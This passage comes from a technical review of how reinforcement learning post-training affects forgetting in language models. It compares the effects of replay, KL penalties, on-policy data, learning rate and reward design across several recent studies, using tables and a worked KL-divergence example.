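K is the number of objectives, so the weights average 1. The first part of the score is above 1 while the loss is falling and settles at about 1 once the loss levels off. The second part is larger when the loss fluctuates. Together they reduce the weight on objectives the policy has already learned well, such as formatting.

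The adjustment is small at the paper's setting of T = 5. Suppose there are only two objectives: formatting, which has levelled off completely and has a score of 1, and answer accuracy, which has levelled off but still fluctuates and has a score of 1.3. Their weights are then 0.97 and 1.03. This 6% difference seems small to account for RECAP's lead of nearly 5 points over equal weights on MathVerse, though the weights can differ more early in training.

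The formula also, oddly, gives less weight to a skill that is getting worse than to one that has stopped improving. If the loss on a replayed skill rises from 1 to 1.25, the first part of its score drops to 0.8 and the total to about 0.88. The protection against forgetting therefore probably comes mostly from the replayed data. Equal-weight replay had already brought LISA back to its original level.

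We can expect replay to protect only abilities that resemble the replayed data, and even that isn't certain. The data included finding objects from a description, which is close to LISA. It also included reading text in images, yet equal-weight replay scored slightly lower on OCRBench v2 than no replay.

### Forgetting inside the trained domain

A policy can also lose skills in the field it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026) measures this loss on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. F excludes such losses, but they show that an exact reward doesn't reliably preserve even the skills it rewards.

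For each problem, the researchers record the policy's success rate before training (m₀), its best rate at any checkpoint so far (m*) and its current rate (m). The average change then splits into two parts:

$$m - m_0 = \underbrace{(m^* - m_0)}_{\text{attained gain}} - \underbrace{(m^* - m)}_{\text{unrecovered loss}}$$

Training Qwen3-8B-Base on competition mathematics produced an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5, so losses cancelled more than 60% of the gains and left a net gain of 10.7. Replaying the model's own earlier correct answers reduced the attained gain to 22.1 points but also reduced the unrecovered loss to 4.5, which raised the net gain to 17.6.

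GRPO contributes to the problem because it gets no training signal from a prompt that the policy always answers correctly. The policy can drift until it always answers that prompt incorrectly, and then there is no correct answer to reward. On cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, ordinary training stalled at 31.8% accuracy, while training with replay reached 58.6%.

One experiment held the reward and data fixed and varied the order of the SFT examples, which were successful answers collected from reinforcement learning runs. In all six settings, training on the answers in their original order caused more forgetting than training on them shuffled. For Llama-3.2-3B on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

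A KL penalty worked less well than replay on mathematics. The penalty pulls the policy toward the starting model, so it can preserve what that model could already do but not what the policy has learned since. It did better on coding, where the starting model, given 64 attempts, could already solve most of the problems it would ever solve.

### Instruction following with little loss elsewhere

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to obey constraints in a prompt, such as a word limit or a required style. A program checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else. The reward is the average of the two results. QwQ-32B judged about 78% of the constraints in the training data, so the reward is only partly verifiable.

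The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. IFEval is the target skill, and the rest are general tests.

| Test | Tulu 3 SFT: before | After | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.4 | 12.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.4 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 54.8 |
| BBH | 67.4 | 67.9 | 21.5 | 32.2 |
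| DROP | 58.3 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 75.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.9 | 22.0 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

The mean of the six general percentage scores rose by 3.5 points for Tulu and 2.2 for the other model, but most of each increase came from a single test. Tulu's mean rose by only 1.4 points without AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of chat answers and so overlaps with the target. The other model's rose by 0.5 without BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The largest drop on any one test was 1.4 points. Peng and colleagues reasonably conclude that general capabilities did not suffer, at least on these tests, none of which covers translation or safety.

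### A Tibetan model and its missing baseline

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. The main part of their reward measures how close the translation is in meaning to a reference translation, using an embedding model that the team had trained on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs. This part is therefore a learned, domain-informed reward rather than a verifiable one. A second part comes from a program that checks whether the answer mixes scripts.

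The policy was trained with SFT on 5,000 examples, then with reinforcement learning on about 90,000 more. The comparison model was trained with SFT on all the data. On CMRC, a Chinese reading test, the reinforcement learning model scored 46.97 and the SFT model 41.82.

This comparison is between two trained models, and the paper gives no CMRC score for the model before training, so F can't be calculated. The paper does report each model's average prediction loss per token on the CMRC passages, which was 2.61 before training, 2.85 after reinforcement learning and 3.25 after SFT. A typical token therefore became 22% less likely after reinforcement learning and 47% less likely after SFT. Despite the paper's title, reinforcement learning made the model somewhat worse at predicting these passages, though much less so than SFT.

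The SFT model had also learned more. Its translations scored 0.60 on BLEU, compared with 0.45 for the reinforcement learning model's, and GPT-5.2 preferred the SFT translations 59% of the time and the others 34%. The SFT model had trained for three passes instead of one, at 40 times the learning rate. An earlier SFT checkpoint with a BLEU score of 0.45 might have forgotten no more than the reinforcement learning model did. When the team trained models to write Tibetan headlines instead, the gap on CMRC was only 0.9 points.

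### Learning from the model's own answers

A rival explanation for all these results is that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because the model trains on its own answers (on-policy data), and that the reward contributes little. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* both argue for this explanation.

*Retaining by Doing* trained Llama and Qwen models on one skill at a time and measured the average drop on other tests, including two on safety. The SFT data consisted of correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GRPO rewarded the policy's own correct answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, were:

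| Target skill | SFT: gained | Lost elsewhere | GRPO: gained | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Here the loss is relative to the model before training, so the last column shows almost no tax in two of the three cases.

Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p. The closest policy that always answers correctly keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the original policy is −log p. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. SFT instead moves the policy toward the answers in its dataset, however improbable they were under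 the original policy.

But the reward still decides which answers count as correct. In this invented example, the policy learns from its own answers in both cases:

| Answer | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward that also favours clear explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, poorly explained | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Correct, clearly explained | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Wrong | 50% | 0% | 0% |
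| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Both trained policies are always correct, but the second has drifted more than twice as far. A domain-informed reward that scores some acceptable answers higher than others may therefore increase drift. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives a similar result for policies that learn from a teacher model. If forgetting follows KL divergence, a teacher that changes the proportions among correct answers causes extra forgetting at the same success rate.

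### Separating the reward from the source of the answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared training methods and found that the source of the answers mattered, while penalising wrong answers made little difference. All the methods used the same standard of correctness, so the comparison did not test the accuracy of the reward.

*Retaining by Doing* also varied when the policy wrote the answers used for SFT. Training on correct answers written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the policy wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The same program checked the answers in both cases, so the timing explains the difference.

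A third comparison, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), used the same teacher for two ways of training a policy to code. The teacher was a version of the policy itself. The policy forgot less when the teacher guided it on its own answers than when it was trained with SFT on answers the teacher wrote. The first method also balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, which also uses the policy's own answers, so the training signal seems to matter as well as the source of the answers.

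*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) instead found that the learning rate largely determined how much the policy forgot. In its controlled comparisons, learning from the policy's own answers gave no consistent advantage, and a low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting without reducing performance on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* had found that SFT at a low rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same target score. The results may differ because *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trained on a teacher's full probabilities for each token, while *Retaining by Doing* trained on finished answers.

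Few experiments change the reward while keeping the source fixed. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for keeping translations to a suitable length, and the CMRC score fell by about 2 points. This is consistent with the idea that a more demanding reward requires more drift, but it is one result on one test. Peng and colleagues trained models with only the program's checks, only QwQ-32B's judgments, or both. This comparison could have been an excellent test, but they published only the models' instruction-following scores.

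### How well drift predicts forgetting

The link that Shenfeld and colleagues found between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold across tasks and methods. In *Retaining by Doing*, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles had a KL divergence of 70.6 and showed no drop in performance on other tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by SFT on general knowledge had a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points.

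*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift. Two runs had nearly identical drift, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other kept 95%. A reinforcement learning run with similar drift forgot almost nothing, although it improved by only 2.4 points on its target.

The Tibetan models are another exception. On the Chinese passages, the average KL divergence from the original model was nearly the same after reinforcement learning (0.041) and SFT (0.040), but SFT damaged the model's predictions far more. The largest shifts on individual tokens were somewhat bigger after SFT, so the average may not reflect the changes that matter.

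### Why the results differ

Longer training probably increases the loss of other abilities, but it can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning-only model in Phan and colleagues' experiment fell below its starting point on perception after about 100 steps. The GRPO runs in *Retaining by Doing* lasted roughly 190 to 310 steps, judging by the dataset and batch sizes, and mostly lost nothing.

The KL penalty explains even less. Phan and colleagues trained without one and saw a large loss on LISA, while Shenfeld and colleagues saw very little forgetting, also without one. When *Retaining by Doing* removed the penalty, the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

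The type of model may matter more. The clearest losses outside the trained task occurred in vision-language models, where written reasoning and marking a region of an image are very different tasks. *RL Forgets!* (Luo and colleagues) also found forgetting in such models, despite accurate rewards. But models that process images don't always forget. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, and it kept most of its ability to open and close drawers, though those two tasks are much more alike.

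Distance between tasks could explain both results. In a simulation with simple probability curves, *Retaining by Doing* found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the policy already did.

Results can conflict simply because studies use different benchmarks. Luo and colleagues note that earlier studies of forgetting often used datasets published years before the model, which may make those abilities easier to retain. When they built a benchmark from more recent data, the forgetting appeared. Phan and colleagues' reasoning-only policy would have seemed to have a bonus if they had tested it only on MMBench and VizWiz, and a substantial tax if only on LISA.
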